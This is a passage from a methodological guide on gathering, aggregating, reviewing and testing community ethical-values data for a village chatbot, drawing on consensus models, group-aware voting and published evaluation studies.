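Whether this happens depends on what the others do when they don't know the answer. Suppose one elder knows the whole custom, and four others each know half of it and guess independently on the rest. The expert will match each of them on 75% of yes-or-no questions, while they will match one another on 62.5%. The model will give the expert a competence of 1 and the others 0.5. The expert scores higher here because people who guess independently often disagree with each other.

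But the four may share a mistake. Suppose there are 40 questions, and all five elders agree on 30 of them. The remaining ten concern exceptions that only the expert knows, such as what happens when the uncle has land to sell, and the other four elders answer them with the ordinary rule. The four match one another on every question, and the expert matches each of them on 75%. The model therefore estimates a competence of 1 for each of the four and 0.5 for the expert, and it assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong answer on all ten exceptions.

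The test for a single culture won't detect this, because one competence value per person explains every match rate exactly. Even if five of the 20 elders knew all ten exceptions, the first factor would still be 4.9 times as large as the second.

The one question the model got wrong in the students' test was whether an actor called Burton played Spartacus in the film. He didn't, but most of the students thought he did.

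The objection is therefore right about shared errors. These are likely when a custom has exceptions, because many people learn the rule but few learn the exceptions, which are what the researcher most needs elders for. The same statistics would also appear if the fifth elder were the only one from the River clan, where a different rule applies, or if she were mistaken. The researcher can't tell these possibilities apart from match rates, but can by asking the elder for her reasons. Before accepting the model's answers, the researcher should list every question on which someone the village recognises as an expert was in the minority, and go back to that person to ask why.

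### Asking people what others will say

Asking people to predict others' answers can sometimes reveal that a minority knows more. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, ask people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. People who know something unusual often know that it is unusual. In its simplest form, the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

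Suppose 14 Hill elders say the man must pay even if his uncle has land to sell, and six say he needn't. The 14 have never heard of the exception and predict that 90% of elders will say "pay". The six know that many people have forgotten it and predict 70%. The average prediction for "pay" is (14 × 90 + 6 × 70)/20, or 84%, but only 70% gave that answer. "Needn't pay" got 30%, more than the predicted 16%, so the method chooses the minority's answer.

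McCoy and Prelec develop this idea into a statistical model that can also estimate respondents' expertise across several questions. They report good results in seven studies, on topics including art prices and skin lesions. The questions in these studies all have answers that someone can check, whereas a question about a custom may have more than one answer.

This method could give a badly wrong result if the researcher used it on Hill and River together. Hill elders who rarely think about River's rule would underestimate how many people follow it, so River's answer would be surprisingly popular and would be taken as the custom of the whole village. The method could also select a single eccentric's answer because nobody expected it. It is best used within one clan, to find exceptions for a follow-up interview.

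### More than one set of shared answers

The single correct answer per question is the assumption that fits this village worst. Later versions of the consensus model drop it. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, describe one in which a population may have several sets of shared answers, and each person draws on one of them. For ratings on a scale, a person's judgement is their group's shared answer plus an error, whose typical size is

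difficulty of the question/competence of the person.

The model also allows for people who use only the ends of a scale or rate everything high. It estimates the groups, their answers and each person's competence together.

Suppose people rate from 1 to 5 how wrong it is for a man to refuse to pay for his father's brother's son, and the shared answer is 4.5 in Hill and 2.5 in River. A River elder who answers 2 is 2.5 points from Hill's answer but only 0.5 from River's. A model with one set of shared answers would rate him as ignorant, while a model with two could rate him as an expert on River's custom.

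This answers the objection about conformity for River, as long as the sample includes enough River elders to show a pattern. It doesn't help the lone expert on exceptions, because one person can't form a group with shared answers. She still depends on an interviewer asking why she disagrees.

Gürkan and Suchow's second extension uses a neural network's representation of each item to predict shared answers to questions nobody has answered. They report that it worked better than earlier versions for judgements of risks, healthy foods, leaders, faces and humour. It could be useful for deciding which questions to ask next, though not as a replacement for the elders' own answers.

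In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), the same two researchers applied a multi-group model to 2,105 American adults' answers to 62 questions about the risks, benefits and regulation of AI. The model sorted the respondents into four groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One of the smaller groups was consistently more positive than the others, and another was consistently more negative. An average across all respondents would mostly have reflected the largest group.

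These groups exist only in the statistics. The 166 people in the smallest one have probably never met, and they have no council that could approve anything for them. The Hill and River clans exist whether or not a program finds them. If the program's groups don't match the clans, the researcher should find out what else divides people before she labels anyone's answers.

### Language models in the consensus model

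Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the consensus model to compare language models with people in ten countries. They took human answers on 12 subjects from the World Values Survey, then put the questions to ten language models. Each model answered under six different prompts that told it which country to answer for, which gave 60 sets of machine answers per country.

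Pothugunta and Lalor first analysed the models and the people together, as if the models lived in the same place. On some subjects, the models had higher competence scores than the average person. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the models knew the culture better, because the score measures only how closely answers match the majority's pattern. A survey of values asks people for their own views, so someone with a low score may hold an unusual opinion rather than lack knowledge of the culture.

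Next, they analysed people and models separately. They measured how often the two groups' shared answers matched after rounding, and how much more of the variation the first factor explained among the models than among the people. A positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than the people did. The table shows four of the subjects. Each cell gives the result for the five most ethnically diverse countries, then the result for the five least diverse.

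| Subject | Shared answers that matched | Extra agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +0.17 / +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% / 50% | −0.10 / −0.22 |

On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the majority's but overstated how much people agreed. On science and technology, the models' answers were similar to one another but often differed from people's. On ethics, the models' answers matched people's on half the questions or fewer, and the models agreed with one another less than people did.

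Some of these figures partly reflect the method. The survey puts many of its ethical questions on a ten-point scale, so shared answers of 3 and 4 count as a mismatch. Five of the ten models come from Alibaba's Qwen family and may agree because they are related, and all ten are older than the leading models of late 2026. Even so, the study gives a builder a good reason not to use language models as extra respondents. If she adds 60 sets of model answers to those of 20 elders, the models' answers will largely determine which answers count as shared, and each elder's estimated competence will depend on agreeing with them.

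### Approval across groups

None of these methods is suitable for choosing rules that Hill and River will both have to live under. For that, the researcher needs principles that each clan can accept. *Community Models*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a tool that CIP developed for finding them. CIP also worked with Anthropic on the constitution drawn from the American public.

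Members of a community propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals using Polis, an online polling tool. Software then groups the voters by how they voted. A principle enters the constitution only if it has high support in every group, a rule CIP calls group-aware consensus. Strong opposition from one group therefore defeats a principle even if most people favour it.

One simple way to express such a rule as a score is to multiply the groups' approval rates. Suppose the voters fall into two groups, one of 10 people and one of 90.

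| Principle | Support in the group of 10 | Support in the group of 90 | Total support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (10%) | 81 (90%) | 82 | 0.09 |
| Second | 7 (70%) | 63 (70%) | 70 | 0.49 |

The first principle has more supporters, but the second scores far higher because both groups support it. With a very small group, a single "no" could reduce the product to zero. Adding 1 to each number of supporters and 2 to each group's size prevents this, and gives the two principles scores of 0.15 and 0.46.

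Multiplying the groups' approval rates together is useful for ranking principles within one community, but a fixed pass mark would be misleading because the product tends to shrink as the number of groups grows. Five groups with 80% approval each give a product of 0.33, while two groups with only 60% each give 0.36. Requiring a minimum level of approval in every group avoids this problem.

In the case of the man who sent half the money, "wrong" scores 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and "acceptable" scores 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Neither judgement should become a rule for the whole village. But if eight of the ten elders and seven of the ten younger adults accept "he may send half if he tells his uncle openly why", that principle scores 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Approval across groups can identify such a compromise only if somebody proposes it.

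The rule gives every group something close to a veto. This protects River from having Hill's custom imposed on it, but it would also let a small group of husbands block a principle that helps wives keep their own earnings.

The rule also favours vague principles, since hardly anyone votes against "be respectful". CIP found that people readily agreed on broad ideas but had much more trouble defining what a chatbot should do. Some principles were more concrete. The constitution of the Second Life Project, a CIP partner community for people returning to society after long prison sentences, required the chatbot to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

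The other two communities CIP describes were Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian digital influencers. All three completed a constitution and got a working chatbot, which checked each draft answer against the community's principles and revised it, without further training of the model. But members didn't use the chatbots much afterwards. CIP concluded that people can already prompt an ordinary chatbot to suit themselves, and that shared rules matter more for systems an individual can't control, such as an AI tutor chosen by a school district. On that reasoning, a constitution is more useful to a village if its school or council runs the chatbot.

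The high-scoring principles are still only a draft, which the council can adopt or reject.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

When people disagree on a matter of opinion, the researcher will usually want to keep that disagreement in the data. It is less obvious how a language model should handle it.

One option is to train on the distribution itself. If *q* is the probability the model gives to "wrong", training on the 11-to-9 split minimises

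−(0.55 × ln *q* + 0.45 × ln(1 − *q*)),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.55. Training on the 20 answers as separate records has the same effect. With a single majority label, the lowest value comes when *q* reaches 1, so the model learns to be certain about something that divided the village.

A *q* of 0.55 is a more accurate estimate of these 20 answers, but a chatbot that relies on it will give poor advice. If the chatbot picks its verdicts at random according to these probabilities, two men with the same story may get opposite advice. If it always picks the likelier verdict, it will say "wrong" every time and the minority view will again be lost. A pooled distribution also hides the disagreement between the elders and the younger adults.

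It is better to describe the disagreement in the text the model is trained to write. For example, a researcher could write that most elders would call this wrong because the uncle would have paid in full, while most younger adults would accept it because the man's own child comes first. The model then learns both positions and the reasons for them. These records take longer to write because the researcher needs people's reasons as well as their verdicts.

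Another option is to give the model separate labels for each group. It can then learn that an elder will say "wrong" with probability 0.9 and a younger adult with probability 0.2. Predicting each group's majority answer would be mistaken about only three of the 20 people, compared with nine if the model used the single label "wrong" for everyone.

The chatbot would stereotype those three people. The problem grows when it builds a profile from several questions. Suppose 90% of elders give the same answer to each of ten questions, and their answers to different questions are unrelated. Only about 35% of elders will then hold the majority view on all ten. If 80% of younger adults agree on each question, only about 11% of them will match the profile of the "typical" younger adult.

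A model can learn about individuals instead. Ren and colleagues' best model for their 23 tweet annotators turned each tweet into 256 numbers and learned separate weights on those numbers for each annotator. They also cite earlier work suggesting that when annotators' personal details improve predictions, the gain often comes from individual habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. This is another reason to be careful with labels such as "elder" and "young".

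This approach needs far more data than a village can supply. Each annotator labelled about 5,000 tweets on average, whereas an elder might judge 50 cases. The model also has no information about people who weren't annotators, and they will make up most of a chatbot's users. A detailed model of one elder's moral judgements could let other people imitate her, so she would need to consent separately to its creation.

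For the village's chatbot, labels by clan are easier to defend than labels by age, because Hill and River have different rules and a man needs to know which rule his relatives will hold him to. The chatbot can ask him his clan and report its tradition by saying, "Hill custom puts this duty on you." It shouldn't guess at his own values by saying, "As a Hill man, you will want to pay." He may be asking for advice because he disagrees with his clan.

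## Checking the data with the community and testing the trained model

The researcher has turned 60 interview records into 600 training records, with separate labels for the Hill and River clans. The training records may misstate what people think or what the custom requires. Even if they are accurate, a model trained on them may give bad advice. She should check the records with community members before training, and test the model afterwards.

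### A separate test for each claim

To check a claim about villagers' opinions, the researcher needs new respondents, because asking the original ones again would only show whether their views had changed. The researcher draws a new probability sample of villagers and asks them privately to judge cases from the dataset, without telling them the recorded verdicts. A record passes if most of the new respondents give the verdict that the record attributes to most villagers.

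Suppose she tests 100 of the 600 records, chosen at random, and 88 pass. For a share close to 0 or 1, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the usual margin of error:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²))/(1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* at 0.88, *n* at 100 and *z* at 1.96, the interval runs from about 80% to 93%. If the panel had judged all 600 records, it would probably have rejected between 40 and 120 of them. This interval reflects only the chance involved in choosing the records. Another panel might reject different records, and testing more records wouldn't make this panel more typical of the village.

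She should also check which clan each of the 12 failed records was about, because the overall pass rate of 88% may not describe either clan. If 80 of the tested records were about Hill and 20 about River, and ten of the failures were River's, then 78 of Hill's 80 records passed but only half of River's did.

To test a claim about a tradition, the researcher needs elders who took no part in making the records. A village with only 20 elders has few to spare, so she should hold some back from the start. If she interviews 14 and keeps six for the test, the 14 are still more than the nine that the cultural consensus model requires for 99% confidence at an average competence of 0.7. She gives the six a situation, asks what the custom requires, and compares their answers with the records. If she has already interviewed everyone, she could ask elders in a neighbouring village with the same custom,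 but a mismatch might then reflect a real difference between the villages.

Only a recorded decision by the body named in the agreement, not a percentage, can support a claim of authorisation. Someone outside the project should be able to confirm the decision with that body. The record should give the date, the procedure, the permitted use, any conditions and the exact version of the dataset. Software can identify the version by computing a short code from the file, which changes if anyone alters a single entry. If the council approved version 3 and the company trained its model on version 5, the codes won't match, and the approval doesn't cover the model.

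### Community review, step by step

Community members review the recorded values and may correct, restrict or withdraw them. This gives them control over the records, but it isn't an independent test of accuracy, because many of them supplied the data.

The researcher first goes back to each contributor with their own records. She shows them each record in full, including the exceptions, the reason and the permitted use, along with an example of the advice a chatbot might give from it, because most people will spot a mistake in advice more easily than one in a table. She works in the village's language and reads the records aloud, or plays recordings, for anyone who doesn't read. At five minutes each, 60 records take five hours, so she needs several sessions.

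She then presents the records to the village, leaving out contributors' names unless they want credit. Anyone bound by a rule may object, privately if they wish, including people she never interviewed. Contributors can correct their own words. If someone disputes that a rule is the custom, the question goes to the elders of the clan concerned. The council settles disputes about who may use a record.

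She logs each change with the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and the role of whoever decided. Unresolved objections stay in the log beside the record. When a contributor withdraws a record, the log should show only that it was withdrawn, because keeping the old wording would defeat the purpose of withdrawing it.

Some projects remove disputed material instead. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) describes CAB-Igbo, a test of 296 questions about Igbo life in Nigeria. Native speakers checked every question for accuracy, language and cultural fit, and the team changed or dropped any they couldn't agree on. This is reasonable for a test that needs an answer key, but in a dataset of values it would make the community look more united than it is.

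Reviewers from the same community don't all notice the same errors. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, ran four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers from public elementary schools in Hawai'i. The teachers discussed how chatbots misrepresent Hawaiian culture and sketched tools for auditing chatbots' output for harm. Most found a chatbot's arithmetic problem about picking pineapples offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in colonisation, but some saw no bias in it. Teachers in one workshop had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't judge a chatbot's picture of one.

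Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest tiers of trust, in which newcomers flag doubtful output and more experienced members review it. When reviewers disagree, they write down their reasons and can read how others judged similar cases. Teachers from a Hawaiian-language programme also wanted to trace who had taught the author of a source, because stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations. In the village, a reviewer might likewise trust a rule more after finding out which elder taught it to the speaker.

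The workshop groups disagreed about who should run such a system. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. The team sketched the tools but didn't build or test them. The teachers had volunteered, and they heard a short talk about AI's biases before giving their views. The study is useful evidence of what reviewers may ask for, but it can't show that tiers of trust catch more errors.

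### When people approve out of courtesy

An elder may approve a record because the researcher is a guest, because he has accepted her fee, because calling the record wrong would insult the elder who gave it, or because he is tired and wants to go home. Approvals given for these reasons raise the approval rate but are weak evidence that the records are accurate.

She can measure this by planting errors. She makes 20 false records by changing one detail in each, such as replacing the father's brother with the mother's brother, and mixes them with the real ones. Suppose reviewers approve 88% of the real records and eight of the 20 false ones. If courtesy makes people approve anything, true or false, at the same rate, the share of real records they would have endorsed on the merits is

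(*a* − *f*)/(1 − *f*),

where *a* is the approval rate for real records and *f* the rate for false ones. Here it is 0.48/0.60, or 80%. If reviewers had approved 16 of the 20 false records, it would have been only 40%. Twenty planted errors give a rough estimate of courtesy. With eight approvals, the uncertainty about *f* alone puts the corrected figure anywhere from about 69% to 85%.

The researcher should tell reviewers beforehand that she has put some mistakes in the records on purpose, or they may reasonably feel tricked. The warning also gives polite elders permission to object, though it may lead other reviewers to reject correct records. She must remove every planted mistake before training.

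In a blind comparison, reviewers see two versions of the same record, one from the dataset and one written by an outsider or an ordinary chatbot, and choose the one that a knowledgeable villager would give. Because they must choose, they can't approve both out of courtesy. If they choose the dataset's version in 42 of 60 pairs (70%, with an interval of 57% to 80%), they can probably tell the difference. A result near 50% would suggest that the interviews had added little that villagers recognise. The two versions need similar length and style, or reviewers may simply pick the one that sounds like an elder.

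*HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) used this method to choose between two sets of instructions for translating moral stories into French. Three annotators compared translations of 100 stories without knowing which instructions had produced each one, and the majority preferred those from the more detailed instructions 80% of the time.

People may also accept a proposed answer for reasons other than politeness. *ScopeBench* labels 3,323 norms as either universal or specific to a culture. Its annotators confirmed or rejected proposed labels. In the published set, all three annotators agreed on 93% of the universal norms and at least 98.6% of the specific ones. When two people labelled a sample of 100 norms from scratch, half of each kind, their kappa was 0.78, which means they agreed on about 89. The pair may have known the cultures less well, but the gap could also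 arise because a proposed label influences the people checking it. It is safer to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the recorded one.

### Four annotators and three psychologists

Leteno and colleagues also checked whether French people accept the values in their dataset, which contains 12,000 stories translated from English. In each story, someone can follow or break a norm, such as answering a parent's phone call. Four French annotators judged 500 norms with their moral and immoral actions. The team counted an entry as accepted if no more than one annotator disagreed, as uncertain if two did, and as rejected if three or four did.

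By this rule, 98% of the norms fitted France. Annotators rejected the labels of 1% of the moral actions and 4.2% of the immoral ones, and another 7.2% of the immoral ones were uncertain. But the rule is lenient. Four randomly chosen annotators would accept a norm about 74% of the time if a quarter of French people would reject it, and 31% of the time if half would.

The project's annotators were ten adult students, eight of them in computer science, who received course credit. They are a narrow sample of the French population, and students may hesitate to criticise a project that gives them credit. The check also couldn't reveal missing norms, because annotators judged only stories that already existed in English. Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset lacks some subjects on which France and the United States differ strongly, such as carrying weapons. Projects therefore need to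 ask reviewers what is missing as well as what is wrong.

A check is useful only if a bad result can change the dataset. In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, a language model rewrote English counselling conversations for South Africa. It added ideas from the Ubuntu ethic, then Christian scripture, then African proverbs. Three psychologists rated samples of the changes on a five-point scale. The Ubuntu changes averaged 3.82 and the proverbs 3.86, but the scripture averaged only 2.36. One psychologist said they would generally keep religious remarks out of their practice.

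The team attributed the low score to secular Western norms in psychology and took it as support for the need for cultural adaptation. If both high and low scores confirm the approach, the approach can't fail the test. The explanation is also doubtful because, according to the same paper, two of the psychologists are grounded in African psychology. The scale appears as 0 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, but 2.36 is below both midpoints.

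The team could still be right that many clients would welcome scripture. Psychologists know what is sound practice, but they can't speak for clients, and no clients took part. One of the three psychologists had also helped write the chatbot's test cases, and so was a less independent judge of the project. The reasonable next step would have been to ask clients and leave scripture out until they answered.

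### What to compare the trained model with

If the records pass and the researcher trains a chatbot on them, she should compare it with the same chatbot before training to see whether training changed anything. She should also compare it with one that was not trained on the records but has the village's rules in its prompt, because prompting is cheaper and lets the council change or withdraw a rule without retraining.

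Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, made a similar comparison. They trained one language model to write out the norms relevant to a situation, then put those norms into the prompt of a smaller, unchanged model, which answered the user. They also fine-tuned the smaller model directly. For SafeWorld and CultureBank, two sets of cultural questions, the table gives the share of answers containing at least one expected norm. SOCIAL is a multiple-choice test in social studies.

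| How the smaller model answered | SafeWorld | CultureBank | SOCIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 52.4% | 81.3% | 94.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 58.8% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| With norms from an untrained larger model | 72.7% | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| With norms from the trained larger model | 76.8% | 81.6% | 97.7% |

Fine-tuning beat the untrained model on SafeWorld, but putting norms in the prompt worked better, even when an untrained model wrote them. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on SOCIAL by more than ten points, which is a good reason to include a test of unrelated skills. A builder who tested only on SafeWorld, and only against the untrained model, would have missed both results and concluded that fine-tuning worked. The comparison with prompting isn't entirely fair, because the model that wrote the norms was more than twice as large. Fine-tuning also did best on another CultureBank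 measure, the share of an answer's claims that matched the expected norms.

Another language model scored the SafeWorld and CultureBank answers. As a check, two people rated a sample of answers to 50 SafeWorld questions. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers containing an expected norm from 52% to 64% by the automated scores, but only from 51% to 55% by the human ratings. The margins of error are wide with 50 questions, but an automated judge biased toward one method can reverse a comparison. Uzor and colleagues likewise found that automated ratings matched human ratings on language quality but not on the accuracy of cultural knowledge.

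If the trained chatbot gives the answers in the records, training has worked, but the answers may still be wrong. Leteno and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral, to prefer either the moral or the immoral actions in their stories. As few as 84 examples had a visible effect, and with 840 the model nearly always preferred whichever kind they had rewarded. A model would probably learn just as easily from a dataset that reversed the village's custom.

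### New cases, conflicts and the village's language

The researcher should test the chatbot on cases it hasn't seen. Because she made ten training records from each interview record, setting aside 60 of the 600 at random would leave close copies of the test records in the training data. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by dividing their norms into training and test groups before writing situations for them, so that all versions of a norm stayed in one group. She can do the same with interview records, as long as she also checks for elders who described the same rule. Some test cases should fall under a rule she never taught the chatbot, such as one about land boundaries. The chatbot should answer these by saying it doesn't know the village's custom.

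Other cases should bring two duties into conflict. Muthugala and colleagues' records always support a value, so they give a model little practice with such conflicts. The researcher can write pairs of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the uncle has land to sell. If the chatbot gives the advice to pay in both cases, it has learned the verdict but not the exception to it.

The results also depend on how the model is tested. Leteno and colleagues gave Mistral a norm and two possible actions, written in English. When they asked it to choose, it picked the moral action about 94% of the time. When they compared the probabilities it assigned to each version of the story, the moral version was more probable in only 46% of cases. A village chatbot gives advice in conversation, so most of its test should consist of conversations.

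The language of a test can greatly affect a model's score. On CAB-Igbo's multiple-choice questions, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 99.0% in English and 46.1% in Igbo, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only about one point. Uzor and colleagues also asked for written answers to 59 of the questions. Native-speaker ratings showed that most of the models lacked accurate and detailed cultural knowledge even in English, so their high multiple-choice scores in English had hidden gaps in what they could explain. This knowledge didn't get significantly worse in Igbo, where the decline was mainly in the language and its suitability to the situation.

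These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so their scores may be out of date. Some scores were also too low for technical reasons. GPT-OSS 20B returned 11,826 blank answers out of 19,536, often because it reached its length limit before answering, and the team had to count the blanks as wrong. The researcher should report blank and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

Finally, villagers who didn't help make the dataset compare answers from the untrained, prompted and trained chatbots. They read or hear the answers in random order, without knowing which chatbot gave each one. They say which answer describes the custom correctly and which they would want a relative to receive, since an accurate answer can still be unkind. If they prefer the trained chatbot to the prompted one on 30 of 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval is 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the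 result is undecided. If they prefer it on 120 of 200 questions, the interval is 53% to 67%, which favours training.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The trained chatbot beats the untrained one but not the prompted one | The records are useful, but training on them isn't necessary |
| It does well on old cases and badly on new ones | It has memorised answers |
| It picks the right option but explains it badly | The options are giving away the answer |
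| It does well in English and badly in the village's language | It needs more data in that language, or a different base model |
| An automated judge sees an improvement and villagers don't | The judge is rewarding style or expected phrases |
| Hill members prefer it and River members don't | It has learned mainly Hill's custom |

### Members who dissent, and outsiders

A chatbot that describes a custom accurately can still harm a villager who disagrees with the custom. Suppose a wife wants to spend her wages on her own child's schooling. If the chatbot tells her only that the money should go to her husband's nephew, her husband can use the answer as proof that she is wrong. The average rating may not reveal this problem. If 80 villagers rate the chatbot's advice 4.5 out of 5 and 20 dissenters rate it 2, the average is still 4.

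The researcher should ask dissenters to write some of the test questions and should report their ratings separately. A good answer describes the custom, mentions that some members reject it, and helps the user with what she asked without calling her disloyal. If she says her husband will beat her, the answer should help her find safety, regardless of the custom about money.

A builder can also wrongly assume that an individual has a trait because it is common in the community. The South African counselling chatbot has instructions to assume, where appropriate, that the user is Christian. The team based this on a census in which most people identified as Christian. Even if 80% of users were Christian, the assumption would be wrong for one in five, and a distressed user may not want to correct it.

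A related problem is treating one culture's norm as binding on everyone, which ScopeBench calls "scope inflation". The opposite error, "scope deflation", treats a universal protection, such as the ban on torture, as a local custom. ScopeBench tested 21 models on statements containing such errors. The models handled inflation fairly well, accepting the error or adding another in 2% to 17% of cases, but for deflation the range was 44% to 87%. A builder who trains a chatbot to respect local custom should therefore check that it still recognises abuse.

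Models that labelled a norm's scope correctly didn't reliably give good answers. Six models labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly but gave harmful answers to 40–42% of the misleading statements. Across all 21 models, the correlation between labelling accuracy and harmful answers was 0.09, though with so few models the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. GPT-5.5 wrote every statement and graded the answers, but judges from other companies ranked the models in almost the same order.

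A model that seems to over-apply a norm may be correct. ScopeBench uses the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as an example of Chinese etiquette. In one test, a model would make an inflation error if it also linked such a norm to another country on the list. But the gesture also recalls funerals in Japan, so a model that named Japan would be right. The village's neighbours may share its customs too, so the researcher should ask them before counting such an answer as a mistake.

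She can test the chatbot herself by giving it the school-fees case from a Hill man, a River man, a man from another region and a man who doesn't say where he is from. It should apply each clan's rule only to that clan and ask the last man about his family.

### Revising the data as values change

Some of the Hawaiian teachers complained that chatbots portray their culture as a thing of the past. One said a generated picture of a modern classroom looked like the 1980s. A dataset of values will have the same fault if nobody updates it.

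The researcher could ask a new panel to review 100 randomly chosen records every two years. If the number endorsed fell from 88 to 76, the 12-point drop would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it would probably be more than chance. A five-point drop could easily be noise. She should also revise records after an event that changes the facts behind a rule, such as the government abolishing school fees.

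A change in opinion doesn't necessarily change the custom. If younger adults stop believing that the man must pay, she updates the records of opinion at once, but changes the record of the custom only when the elders report a change. The council's approval can also expire or cover only the old version. She should give outdated records an end date and keep them out of the next model, or delete them if the community wants that. Copies of the old model may remain in use, so the chatbot should be able to tell users the date of its information.

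### What the documentation should report

Readers can tell that most of Leteno and colleagues' annotators studied computer science because the team published a data statement, a standard form for describing language data. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses shorter "source cards" to describe the origin and processing of each dataset it combines. The card for WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, gives the detected language as the linguistic origin, but a conversation in Portuguese could come from Brazil, Portugal or Mozambique.

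Documentation for a dataset of ethical values should report at least the following, leaving out anything that would identify people who want to stay anonymous:

- whether the data support a claim about opinion, a tradition or authorisation, and for which population, tradition or community;
- how many people contributed, in what roles, how the builder found them, and how many refused or withdrew;
- the questions as people heard them, in the original language, and who or what conducted the interviews;
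- which parts of the records came from people, and which a model wrote, translated or expanded;
- agreement within and between groups, and how the builder combined conflicting judgements;
- who tested each claim, how many people and records the test covered, the result with its interval, and how many planted errors reviewers approved;
- what community review changed or removed, and which objections remain open;
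- the authorising body's decision, with its date, conditions, permitted uses and the version it covers;
- how the trained model compared with untrained and prompted versions, in which languages, and how dissenters and smaller groups rated it;
- whom the rules apply to, when the next review is due, and where a member can object or withdraw a record.
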